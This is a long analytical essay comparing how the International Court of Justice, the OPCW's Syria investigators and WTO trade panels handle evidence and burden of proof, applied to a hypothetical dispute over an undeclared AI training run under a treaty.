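On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya during military operations in 2017. Agence France-Presse reported in *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) that this was the first time in its 80-year history that the Court had found a state guilty of genocide. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, lists the main findings of fact: at least 10,000 deaths, more than 700,000 people driven into Bangladesh, and about 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed.

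Before turning to the facts, the judges in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) addressed the standard of proof in a single paragraph (para. 80). As the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the Court repeated that genocide requires fully conclusive evidence and that the certainty it needs depends on how serious the allegation is. Judge Hilary Charlesworth had urged a different approach. Milanovic thinks that in practice the standard is the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the Court avoids the phrase because it belongs to criminal trials.

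Much of the evidence came from two United Nations bodies that applied different standards of proof. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2017 asked only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe each allegation. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which prepares files for criminal prosecutions, applied the criminal standard. The Court gave the Mechanism's reports considerable weight. It was more cautious about the mission's findings because of the lower standard, but it judged the mission's methods rigorous and, on the whole, found its work more credible than similar sources in earlier cases.

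This is a sensible way to use someone else's investigation. If investigators say only that they have reasonable grounds to believe something, a court that must be fully convinced can't adopt their conclusion. The interviews and photographs behind the conclusion may still convince the court, provided the investigators collected them carefully and other evidence supports them. An inspectorate under an AI treaty should therefore preserve its raw evidence and describe its methods, even if it needs only reasonable grounds for its own findings.

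The judges also heard testimony in person. According to the Mechanism's page *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert in January 2026, and Myanmar called one witness. The judgment includes a short, separate passage on Myanmar's refusal to cooperate on some matters.

Some of The Gambia's allegations failed. The Court voted fourteen to one to reject the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The Gambia also failed to prove conclusively the imposition of measures to prevent births, one of the four kinds of genocidal act it had alleged.

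#### The only reasonable inference

The judges disagreed mainly about intent. Myanmar said its forces were fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, which had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that the attacks had happened but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". It was "fully convinced" of an intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya.

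The six dissenters wrote in a joint opinion that they had no doubt Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what the forces did. If either was, intent to destroy the group wasn't the only reasonable inference, and The Gambia had to lose.

Klamberg (2026) points out in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An army can want to expel a group and also to destroy part of it. The dissent therefore does not follow directly from the test just because an army that burns villages might want the villagers gone. A rival explanation defeats the charge only if the evidence supports it and it excludes the intent to destroy. By Klamberg's account, all the judges accepted this distinction but disagreed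 over which inferences the evidence allowed.

*Genocide, in all the circumstances* (Green, 2026) defends the majority by testing the rival explanations against particular findings. The Court found that soldiers systematically shot at Rohingya who were already fleeing their villages. It also found a deliberate process of destroying villages and farmland, building security bases and other structures, and settling other ethnic groups there. Green argues that counter-terrorism doesn't explain either finding, and that a policy of expulsion doesn't explain them away.

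The argument is strong on the shootings, because an army that only wanted people to leave had little reason to fire on them as they left. It is weaker on the resettlement, which one would expect after an expulsion. Collective punishment could account for the shootings but explains the resettlement less well. The majority's case is therefore strongest if a single alternative has to explain the whole pattern, while the dissenters' case is strongest if expulsion and collective punishment can each explain part of it.

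Critics and defenders disagree about how much the judgment changed. In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* had described the Court's rules of evidence as designed to make findings of genocide "institutionally rare". Cohen and Shany (*Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026) think the new approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Milanovic sees little that is new in the Court's general statements about evidence. The formula stayed the same, but the vote shows that even a strict formula leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since nine judges found the evidence fully convincing and six did not.

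### Which standard would a secret training run attract?

The Court has never said how serious a charge must be to count as exceptionally grave and so require fully conclusive evidence. Milanovic believes that this standard also covers crimes against humanity and war crimes. Corfu Channel suggests that it can apply to charges other than atrocities, because the charge there was that Albania had helped Yugoslavia secretly mine Albanian waters. Failing to file a notice about a training run is far less serious than any of these.

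The Court's language is less consistent for lesser charges. In a 1992 border dispute between El Salvador and Honduras, a chamber of the Court settled one point on the balance of probabilities. Yet in Pulp Mills, a case about river pollution, the full Court looked for "conclusive evidence". Judge Christopher Greenwood argued in a separate opinion that Argentina should have had to prove its facts only on the balance of probabilities, because a higher standard would make environmental claims almost impossible to win. His reasoning fits AI disputes well, since in those too the accused state controls the site and the science is uncertain.

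If A alleges only that a large run took place in B without notice, the judges would probably require proof somewhere between the balance of probabilities and clear and convincing evidence, and they might well not say exactly which standard they applied. They would require stronger proof if A alleged that B's government had knowingly hidden the same run in order to build a weapon. A would be wise to make the narrow charge its main one and to add the graver charge only if it has evidence of what officials knew.

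The Court's stated test is the seriousness of the allegation, and an allegation of missing paperwork doesn't become one of deliberate endangerment just because the paperwork concerned a dangerous model. The judges might still consider the narrow charge grave if the treaty itself treated secret runs as a threat to international security.

The narrow charge also lets A avoid the argument that divided the judges over Myanmar, because breaching a plain duty to give notice doesn't depend on intent. But without the logs, A would have only circumstantial evidence that the run took place. Corfu Channel requires such evidence to lead to a single conclusion, so A would still have to rule out rival explanations.

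Even if the company's bills show that the chips weren't answering customers' questions, B can say that the chips carried out many small training runs, none above the threshold. Electricity readings can't show whether there were many small runs or one large one, but the logs or testimony from a project engineer could. If A has only evidence from satellite pictures, power data and chip deliveries, it would probably lose even under the ordinary standard, because many small runs would remain a reasonable explanation.

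A's best first move would therefore be to protect the evidence. A state can ask the Court for provisional measures, binding orders that apply until the final judgment. It doesn't have to prove its case at that stage, but it has to show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that waiting risks irreparable harm to them. The Gambia applied in November 2019, and by late January 2020 the Court had ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence, among other things. A could ask for a similar order covering the data centre's logs, the company's bills and a copy of M's weights.

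Such an order wouldn't give A the records, and the Court has no police to enforce it. But destroying the records would then be a separate breach, much as in its 2026 judgment the Court examined Myanmar's compliance with the 2020 order separately from the charge of genocide. If the records survived, the judges could appoint experts under Article 50 to read them in confidence, though the experts would still need B's permission to enter the site. The final judgment could take much longer. The Gambia waited seven years, and after that long M would be well out of date.

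## How chemical weapons investigators name a perpetrator

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors and laboratory, whereas the International Court of Justice mostly relies on states to bring it evidence. The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 parties that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. OPCW staff have investigated poison gas attacks in Syria since 2014, for most of that time with little help from the government they suspected. An investigator looking into State B's data centre could expect similarly little help from State B.

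### Three bodies and two questions

The OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014. It investigates whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who did.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and blamed a party only if the evidence was at least sufficient. It held the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. The Mechanism closed after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017.

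On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to give the job of identifying perpetrators in Syria to the organisation's own staff. The new Investigation and Identification Team may examine an attack only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that it happened or likely happened, and the Mechanism did not report on it. The team has issued five reports so far, blaming Syria's armed forces in four and Islamic State in one.

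The Team does not decide whether a state has broken the Convention. As the OPCW (2020) explained in the Team's first report, the organisation's political bodies make that decision, and courts decide criminal guilt. The Team concluded in the report that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, responded by giving Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021, a year after the report and four years after the attacks, the conference of all the parties suspended Syria's voting rights.

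### The inspection nobody has demanded

Article IX of the Convention gives every party a more direct remedy. A party that suspects another of a breach can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of the 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. An accused state with 20 allies on the Council would therefore still have to let the inspectors in, whereas most international inquiries need a majority to start.

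No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Accusers have good reasons to hesitate. An inspection that finds nothing publicly clears the accused, and a request precise enough to be useful may reveal an intelligence source. The accused can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. Nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a state determined to hide a violation, although its written rules appear strong.

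The Convention's inspection procedure would have obvious gaps if copied into an AI treaty. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the site. A company can erase training logs in minutes, whereas chemical residues can survive a hurried clean-up. The inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site while they wait, but someone could still send out a copy of model M by cable. The Convention also lists steps that a state may take to protect unrelated secrets during an inspection, including logging off its computers.

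### From a cylinder to a military unit

Two of the Team's reports show how investigators name a perpetrator. On 7 April 2018, during an army offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus, two gas cylinders hit residential buildings. One burst on a roof and released chlorine that killed 43 named people. The other broke through into an empty flat and leaked slowly. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them. The OPCW (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a cylinder that hit a cave system at Kafr Zeita, north of Hama, on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and killing nobody.

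Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so chemists look for the compounds it forms with materials nearby. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the two Douma buildings 14 and 18 days after the attack. It collected 44 samples at one and 20 at the other, including concrete, wood, paint and fabric. The Team later drew on data from 70 samples.

A sample is weak evidence without a chain of custody, the record of who has held it since its collection. Staff at the OPCW's laboratory check each sample's code and seal, split the sample and send the parts to two outside laboratories that have passed the organisation's tests. They add control samples, some containing the chemical in question and some free of it, which helps them detect a laboratory that tends to report false positives. The outside laboratories check the seals again when the samples arrive.

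The record is weaker for evidence that others collected. One of the most telling compounds at Douma was tetrachlorophenol, which chlorine gas can produce but bleach is not known to. The day after the attack, a third party picked up a piece of concrete at the building where people died, and the Team reported the compound in it. The concrete didn't reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until late July, and the Team had to reconstruct where it had been in between. The Mission's own inspectors collected a pillow cover and paint chips containing the same compound at the other building, so the finding doesn't rest on the concrete alone.

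At Kafr Zeita, the Mission didn't receive the cylinder until April 2017, six months after the attack. A munitions specialist matched it to photographs taken the morning after the attack. The Team took 12 new samples from it in October 2024, and all contained traces consistent with chlorine.

#### Witnesses and models

The Team considered 66 witness statements on Douma and 53 on Kafr Zeita, some of them from earlier Mission interviews. It pays nobody for help and doesn't approach people if contact might endanger them. After an interview, translators check the full transcript for interpreting mistakes. For Douma, the Team asked a toxicologist new to the case to compare anonymised accounts from 55 people with the known effects of chlorine.

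Investigators then use computer models to test whether the physical evidence and the witness accounts fit together. Two separately built models of the Douma building showed chlorine collecting in the room under the cylinder, then sinking through the lower floors and out into the street. This matched the samples, in which the most heavily chlorinated compounds came from close to the cylinder and only less chlorinated ones came from the street. The models also helped explain where people died. Residents sheltering in the basement had apparently followed the usual advice to go upstairs in a gas attack, which took them towards the source.

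The modellers' main question at Kafr Zeita was how the cylinder had arrived. One expert inferred from its bulging nose that it had hit the ground at 120 metres a second, within 20 degrees of a right angle to the ground. Another simulated more than 40,000 drops to see which aircraft could have caused such an impact. A helicopter could have done so from above 550 metres at nearly full speed, or from above 800 metres if it was flying very slowly. A plane could also have done so, flying at 110 metres a second and no higher than 150 metres. The Team rejected the plane mainly because 20 witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and because the plane would have needed a flight path that nobody described.

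#### Testing the other stories

Syria and Russia said rebels and rescue workers had staged the Douma attack. The Team asked what someone staging it would have had to do to leave the same evidence, which is a better test than asking whether staging was possible.

To fake traces of chlorine gas with bleach, the obvious candidate, a stager would have had to apply it at different strengths in different places to imitate the way a gas spreads, without knowing where inspectors would take their samples. Wood from both buildings also contained bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, which chlorine gas produces in conifer wood. Applying acid and bleach one after the other, and rinsing the wood in between, could produce the same compounds. But scientists had not yet published this effect of chlorine at the time of the attack, so a stager would have had to imitate a trace that almost nobody knew about.

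Pesticide was another possible source of tetrachlorophenol. In pesticides, however, it comes mixed with a related compound, pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories didn't find.

At Kafr Zeita, the Team considered whether someone had brought in a cylinder from an earlier attack. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the strike show a red-brown surface on the cylinder's broken brass valve. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas turned brass that colour within 30 minutes, while bleach turned it black-green. The colour fades, so the Team inferred that the exposure was recent. It supported this with photographs of a cylinder from a 2018 attack on Saraqib. The colour was visible less than 12 hours after that attack but gone after 14 days. Because this comparison doesn't show how soon within the two weeks the colour faded, the argument also depends on the Team's finding that nobody had reported a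 similar attack nearby in the period before the strike.

Tracing the helicopter to a base was harder. Thirteen airbases were within range. Rebels held six, one was too close to the front line, and satellite images showed no helicopters of the right type at two others. Of the remaining four, Hama was the one witnesses pointed to. These witnesses included at least five of the lookouts who warned local people about aircraft.

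| Step in the Kafr Zeita case | Main evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cylinder released chlorine | Traces in all 12 new samples | Six months passed before the OPCW had the cylinder |
| An aircraft dropped it | Impact damage, and no tall building nearby | The impact speed comes from a simulation |
| The aircraft was a helicopter | 20 witnesses | The simulations also allowed for a low, slow plane |
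| It came from Hama airbase | Elimination of other bases, and lookouts | The base's flight records show no matching take-off |
| The Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, controlled it | Documents and at least one witness | Russia also flew this type of helicopter in Syria |
| A particular commander ordered the attack | General information about who could authorise chlorine | The Team could not establish the chain of command |

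The evidence about aircraft is stronger in the Douma case. Observers recorded five helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23 that evening, and other observers saw five helicopters circling over Douma from 19:10.

### How sure "reasonable grounds" is

The Team's version of this standard is based on what "an ordinarily prudent person" would reasonably believe. The OPCW likens it to the reasonable suspicion that justifies an arrest, and notes that the International Criminal Court needs reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant.

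In practice the Team seems to go further than its formula requires. It tries to eliminate every rival explanation, and it said in both reports that it could find no other plausible account of the evidence as a whole. That is close to the "only reasonable inference" test that divided the judges over Myanmar. But even the lower standard in its formula limits what the Team will conclude. In the Kafr Zeita case, it had been told that such an attack would need orders and that senior commanders had delegated the power to use chlorine, but it declined to say who gave the orders.

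Using the same phrase for every finding also hides differences in the strength of the evidence. The Team has "reasonable grounds" to believe both that the cylinder contained chlorine and that the helicopter came from Hama, although the first finding has much better support. The old Mechanism's grades showed such differences more clearly. An inspectorate for AI should grade each step separately, so that governments can see, for example, that a large training run almost certainly took place but that it is much less certain who controlled it.

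The Team also points out that the Kafr Zeita attack fits a pattern of later chlorine attacks by the same forces. This pattern supports the attribution, but the Team investigated and attributed three of those attacks using the same methods. If those methods are flawed, the pattern may be too. The OPCW says that the Team reached its conclusion independently of the pattern, and the case is strong enough without it.

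### Dissent, mandate and access

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the OPCW. In an engineering assessment leaked in May 2019, inspector Ian Henderson judged that the two Douma cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector complained that managers had removed doubts about the victims' symptoms from a draft report and overstated the significance of low levels of chlorinated compounds.

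The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 that one of the two had played only a minor part in the investigation and that the other had left before most of the analysis took place. Their limited involvement may explain why they disagreed with their colleagues, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

In its 2023 report, the Team answered the substance of the objections. It used experts who were new to the incident, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and commissioned drop tests from two outside institutions. It attributed the oddest symptoms, such as contorted limbs, to seizures caused by lack of oxygen. Its chemical case rests on which compounds were present and where, so low levels matter less. The reply is persuasive, but it is less complete on the cylinders themselves, because Syria reported in July 2021 that they had been destroyed and the new experts could work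 only from the Mission's samples, measurements and pictures.

Russia's main objection is that the 2018 vote was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the conference's powers, and that states therefore have no duty to help the Team. The OPCW answers that the Convention lets the conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to the treaty, and obliges the staff to carry out the tasks it gives them. The Convention's rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report information that might identify a weapon's origin. The OPCW's argument is stronger, especially since the Team only finds facts. But no court has settled the question, and Russia used its objection to justify withholding information about Douma. Governments drafting an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by giving inspectors the power to name a culprit from the start.

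The objection about access is partly right. The Mission visited Douma, but the Team couldn't, and nobody from the OPCW inspected the impact site at Kafr Zeita. Syria's new government offered full access after 2024, but security and logistical problems kept the Team away, and its experts expected to find little after so many years. The lack of a visit hardly affects the chemistry, since the OPCW had the cylinder. It matters more for the flight analysis, because the Team had to take the slope of the ground from satellite data. Assad's government had little standing to complain, since it had prevented the visit, but the analysis still lacks measurements taken at the site.

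### After Assad

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fled the country on 8 December 2024. The new authorities had no reason to protect his government and could open its files, so the investigators' findings could be tested in a way that is rare for disputed investigations.

In September 2025 Syria gave the Team documents, the first time it had cooperated with the Team. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that inspectors and the interim authorities had since uncovered chemical weapons that Assad's government never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). By September it had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according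 to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

The discoveries confirm that Syria's declarations were incomplete, as OPCW staff had suspected for years, and make Assad's other denials harder to believe. They don't show who dropped a particular chlorine cylinder. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so an army can use it as a weapon without keeping a secret stockpile. Aerial bombs are more relevant to the sarin attacks at Ltamenah, where the Team had concluded that planes dropped M4000 bombs. If any of the recovered bombs were M4000s, they would support that finding, though they still wouldn't identify the crew. The decision to restore Syria's vote was a judgement about the new government's conduct and didn't resolve any questions about Douma.

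The documents were a more direct test, with mixed results. Some supported the finding that the Tiger Forces controlled helicopters at Hama. But the base's flight records for 1 October 2016 list no helicopter take-off that fits the attack. Experts told the Team that Syria might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but a matching entry would have strongly supported the Team's finding about the attack, so its absence must count at least a little against it. The missing entry also suggests that the new authorities hadn't doctored the records to incriminate their predecessors.

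Criminal trials will need more proof. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The Team could not trace the order at Kafr Zeita, and prosecutors cannot use a hidden stockpile to prove who gave it.

### What an AI investigator has instead of a sample

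Chlorine marks whatever it touches, regardless of the attacker's wishes, which is why a bed frame could become evidence. By contrast, most traces of a training run are records, such as logs, bills and rental contracts, that the company made itself and can alter.

The closest equivalent to a physical sample would be a copy of M's weights. In some ways this is easier to handle than a sample of concrete. Inspectors can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and any number of laboratories can test identical copies without using up the sample. But the hash can reveal only changes made after the inspectors receive the file. If B's company hands over a different model, the evidence will be worthless even if the custody record is perfect.

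The Team dealt with a similar gap by matching the Kafr Zeita cylinder to photographs from the morning after the attack. If M had been available to the public, State A could similarly record its answers to a large set of questions, with dates and witnesses. Inspectors could later check whether the file they received gave matching answers. A would have to record the answers before making its accusation, while the company still had no reason to change the model.

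The laboratories would also need testing. An inspectorate could give them models whose history it already knew, some trained from scratch and some derived from other models, and approve only the laboratories that reliably told the two kinds apart. These test models would serve the same purpose as the OPCW's control samples.

If B claimed that its chips had carried out many small training runs, inspectors could also test that claim by asking for the models those runs produced. A company that had done the work should have kept at least some of them.

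## How trade panels move the burden between the parties

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no inspectors. When one member accuses another of breaking a trade agreement, a panel of three people, often former trade officials or law professors, reads what both sides file and reports its findings. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out this procedure. Citizens of the disputing states can't sit on the panel unless both sides agree.

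An accused WTO member can delay a panel by objecting to the first request, but it can't block the panel on its own. On 24 November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on extra American duties on its goods, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless everyone present, including Brazil, agrees to drop it.

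Article 11 of the Understanding requires panels to make "an objective assessment of the facts". The WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, explained this duty in 1998 in EC – Hormones, a case the United States and Canada brought against a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. It said a panel should neither redo a national authority's investigation nor simply accept its findings.

The parties can appeal only on points of law, so many factual mistakes survive. In Hormones, the panel misread one of its own scientists. It attributed a risk of up to one in a million to all the oestrogen in treated meat, but the scientist had meant only the small part added to promote growth. The WTO Appellate Body acknowledged the mistake but let it stand, because a panel breaches Article 11 only if its error is serious enough to cast doubt on its good faith. If a panel miscounted the computation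 in State B's data centre, an appeal might well not correct it.

### From an assertion to a prima facie case

In 1995 the United States limited imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India under a temporary agreement on textiles, which allowed such limits when imports threatened serious damage to an industry. India complained, arguing that the limits were an exception to the normal rules and that the United States therefore had to justify them.

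In *United States* (1997), the WTO Appellate Body rejected that argument. It held that India had to prove its claim under the usual rule on the burden of proof, because no court could work if "the mere assertion of a claim might amount to proof". India still won because it supplied enough evidence and the United States couldn't rebut it.

The method has five steps:

1. The complainant identifies the conduct and the rule it breaks, and files evidence and legal argument.
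2. The panel considers whether this material would be enough if nobody answered it. If not, the complainant loses.
3. If it is enough, the complainant has a prima facie case, and the panel presumes that the claim is true.
4. The respondent must then file evidence to rebut the presumption. If it files nothing effective, the panel is legally bound to rule for the complainant.
5. If the respondent does answer, the panel weighs all the evidence together.

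Both sides file their evidence in full, and panels don't pause each time the burden moves. In Korea – Dairy (1999), the Appellate Body held that a panel needn't say whether the complainant has made a prima facie case before it examines the defence.

A respondent that relies on a true exception, such as the one for measures that protect human health, has to prove that the exception's conditions are met. If the treaty between A and B had a similar exception for medical models, B would have to show that model M qualified.

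A duty worded as "shall ensure" does not by itself put the burden of proof on the accused state. The Hormones panel had made Europe prove that its ban was lawful, partly because the food safety agreement uses those words, but the Appellate Body found no connection between them and the burden of proof. An AI treaty under which each state "shall ensure" that no undeclared training run takes place would therefore leave the burden on A, the complaining state. Drafters who want the accused state to prove its innocence would have to say so in the text.

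An AI agreement could also copy Article 5.8 of the food safety agreement, which lets a member demand the reasons for another's trade restriction. The Appellate Body observed that the answer might give the complainant what it needs for a prima facie case. Before any formal dispute began, A could likewise have the right to demand a written account of what a large data centre in B was doing.

The Appellate Body has said that the amount of evidence needed for a prima facie case varies "from measure to measure, provision to provision, and case to case". The American law professor John Barceló called the whole set of concepts "disturbingly ambiguous" in an abstract reproduced in International Law Reporter's *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement* (2008). He feared that a panel might demand overwhelming proof at step 2.

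It is also unclear whether step 4 shifts only the duty to produce evidence or the duty to persuade the panel as well. Suppose A's evidence makes a large run 60% likely, and B's reply brings that down to exactly 50%. If only the duty to produce evidence has shifted, A loses, because it still has to persuade the panel. If the duty to persuade has shifted too, B loses. The first reading is better. The presumption existed because A's evidence had made the run more likely than not, so B rebuts it by bringing the likelihood back down to 50%.

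### Panels and investigators compared

A trade panel can't leave a claim open because the evidence is insufficient. The complainant loses if the evidence is too weak, but once there is a prima facie case, the respondent loses unless it can answer it. Nobody carries a burden of proof before the chemical weapons investigators, who collect what evidence they can and leave a question open when they don't have enough to answer it, as they did over who ordered the attack on Kafr Zeita.

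The panel's method is quicker and doesn't require entering anyone's territory. But a ruling against B might mean only that B failed to answer, perhaps to protect a secret unrelated to the charge. Governments would need to read the panel's reasons before treating such a ruling as proof that the run took place.

Trade panels have one investigative power. Under Article 13, they can seek information from any person or organisation after notifying the government concerned, and members "should respond promptly and fully". But a panel has no duty to use this power. In Hormones, Europe complained that the panel had never asked for data on one of the six hormones, and the Appellate Body replied that nothing in Article 11 obliged it to. The Appellate Body also limited the power in Japan – Agricultural Products (1999), holding that a panel may not rely on its experts to make a case that the complainant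 hasn't made.

### Choosing the experts

Panels usually question scientists individually, instead of asking a committee for an agreed report, because they want to hear where the scientists disagree. In EC – Biotech, the United States, Canada and Argentina claimed that Europe had secretly stopped approving genetically modified crops. Europe denied that any moratorium existed, and no law or published decision had created one. The panel questioned six scientists and asked international organisations about technical terms.

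In 2006 the panel found that there had been a moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. The evidence for it was mostly not scientific. Europe had given no final approvals in that time, five governments had declared they would try to suspend new approvals, and officials had spoken publicly of a moratorium. The panel needed its scientists for narrower points, such as whether gaps in the data could explain particular delays, and it expressly declined to decide whether the crops were safe.

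This could help A somewhat, because the panel inferred an unannounced policy from public evidence. But the moratorium left a gap in a public record of approvals, which a secret training run would not do.

The strictest ruling on experts came in 2008, in US/Canada – Continued Suspension. Europe had revised its hormone ban after losing the first case, and it sued because the United States and Canada kept their retaliatory duties in place. The panel again needed scientists, and international organisations and the parties suggested 71. Of these, 40 were available and 35 sent in their details. At least one party objected to 34 of the 35.

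Two of the six experts the panel chose, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had served on the international committee that judged the hormones safe at certain doses. Boisseau had chaired its 1999 session and Boobis had helped to write the report. Europe defended its new ban by arguing that the committee's work was out of date, so the panel was asking both men to assess criticism of their own conclusions. The panel thought their inside knowledge made them more useful.

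The WTO Appellate Body held that a panel must not appoint an expert if there is an objective basis for "justifiable doubts" about the person's independence. Strong opinions don't disqualify anyone, since an expert should have them. Boobis's funding from drug companies didn't disqualify him, because nobody had linked those companies to the hormones. But the two men's work for the committee did raise justifiable doubts, and the panel had denied Europe a fair hearing by consulting them. The Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings on the ban but couldn't itself decide whether the ban was lawful.

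This test would be hard to meet in a dispute over M. It would disqualify anyone who had helped A's company write its report on M's origin. It would probably also disqualify anyone who owned shares in that company or worked for a direct competitor, and few other people have run a training job above 10^25 FLOP. An AI treaty should set up a list of approved experts before any dispute starts, while neither side knows whom it will want to exclude.

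### Protecting business secrets

Written submissions to a panel are confidential, and a panel may not reveal secret information without permission from whoever supplied it. But each side sees what the other files, and neither may communicate with the panel privately, so B couldn't show the panel its training logs without also showing them to the other side.

Panels deal with this by adopting extra rules for individual cases. They adopted the most elaborate ones for the long American and European disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, in which the evidence included the terms of aircraft sales. Those rules divided secrets into two classes. Only approved people could see either, and they had to read the more sensitive material in secure rooms, on computers with no outside connection. The panels removed the secrets from the published reports. Such rules typically bar employees of competing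 companies from seeing the secrets, so each side relies on government lawyers and outside advisers.

This would work for B's electricity bills, rental contracts and most of its logs, which approved readers can study in a locked room. A's engineers couldn't join them, though they might be the quickest to spot a false entry.

M's weights are a harder case. An expert can learn almost nothing from reading a list of 100 billion numbers, and so has to run the model and test it. At two bytes per number, the file is 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Leaking it would give away the whole product, whereas an aircraft maker whose price list leaks loses only some bargaining power. WTO secrecy has failed before, in February 2006, when campaign groups obtained the confidential interim report in Biotech and put it online.

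A safer version would keep the weights at B's site. Both sides would agree on the tests in advance, neutral experts would run them there on isolated machines, and only the results would leave the site. A would need an approved adviser in the room to be able to challenge the results.

### Trade disputes without an appeal court

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. It has not had three since 11 December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* records. A losing state can therefore block a panel report indefinitely by appealing it, because WTO members can't adopt the report while the appeal is pending and there are no judges to hear it.

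At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again, arguing that the body had invented rights and obligations. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final.

While there is no Appellate Body, some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, treat it as a stopgap for what they expect to be years without an Appellate Body. Barbados became the 60th WTO member to join, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Barbados becomes 60th WTO member to join MPIA*. The participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members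 participating in the MPIA* (2026) include China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, but not the United States. China and the European Union can therefore get a final ruling against each other, while China and the United States can do so only if the loser chooses not to appeal.

A member accused of a breach can also invoke the security exception. The main agreement on trade in goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency, among other cases. The United States says that each member alone judges whether the exception applies. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia disagreed. It held that it could check whether an emergency existed, but accepted Russia's defence. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but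 there is still nobody to hear the appeal.

Another clause in the same article matters more for evidence because it lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. If an AI treaty copied that clause, B could use it to withhold the logs, the bills and M itself.

### What A would have to file

Suppose the treaty between A and B sends disputes to a panel that works this way, but without the security clause. The panel could ask B for records on the first day. In Canada – Aircraft (1999), the Appellate Body held that a panel needn't wait for a prima facie case before asking for information, that members have a duty to answer, and that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal. But the panel could also choose not to ask, so A can't rely on it to obtain the records. B comes under real pressure only when A has enough evidence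 on every part of the charge.

| What A must establish | Evidence that might be enough | How B could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty applied to B | Treaty text and ratification date | The run ended before that date |
| The company trained a model at the site | Statement from a project engineer | Bills showing that the chips served customers |
| One run exceeded 10^25 FLOP | Rental of 10,000 chips for 60 days, and the engineer's account of one continuous job | Logs showing several smaller runs |
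| B gave no notice | The file of notices | A receipt for a notice |

Ten thousand chips, each as fast as a leading 2022 chip, could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, twice the threshold. That shows only that the company could have done the run, and satellite pictures and power readings wouldn't rule out ordinary customer work. On that evidence alone, a panel would probably stop at step 2, and B could keep its records closed. Adding the engineer's statement would get the panel past step 2.

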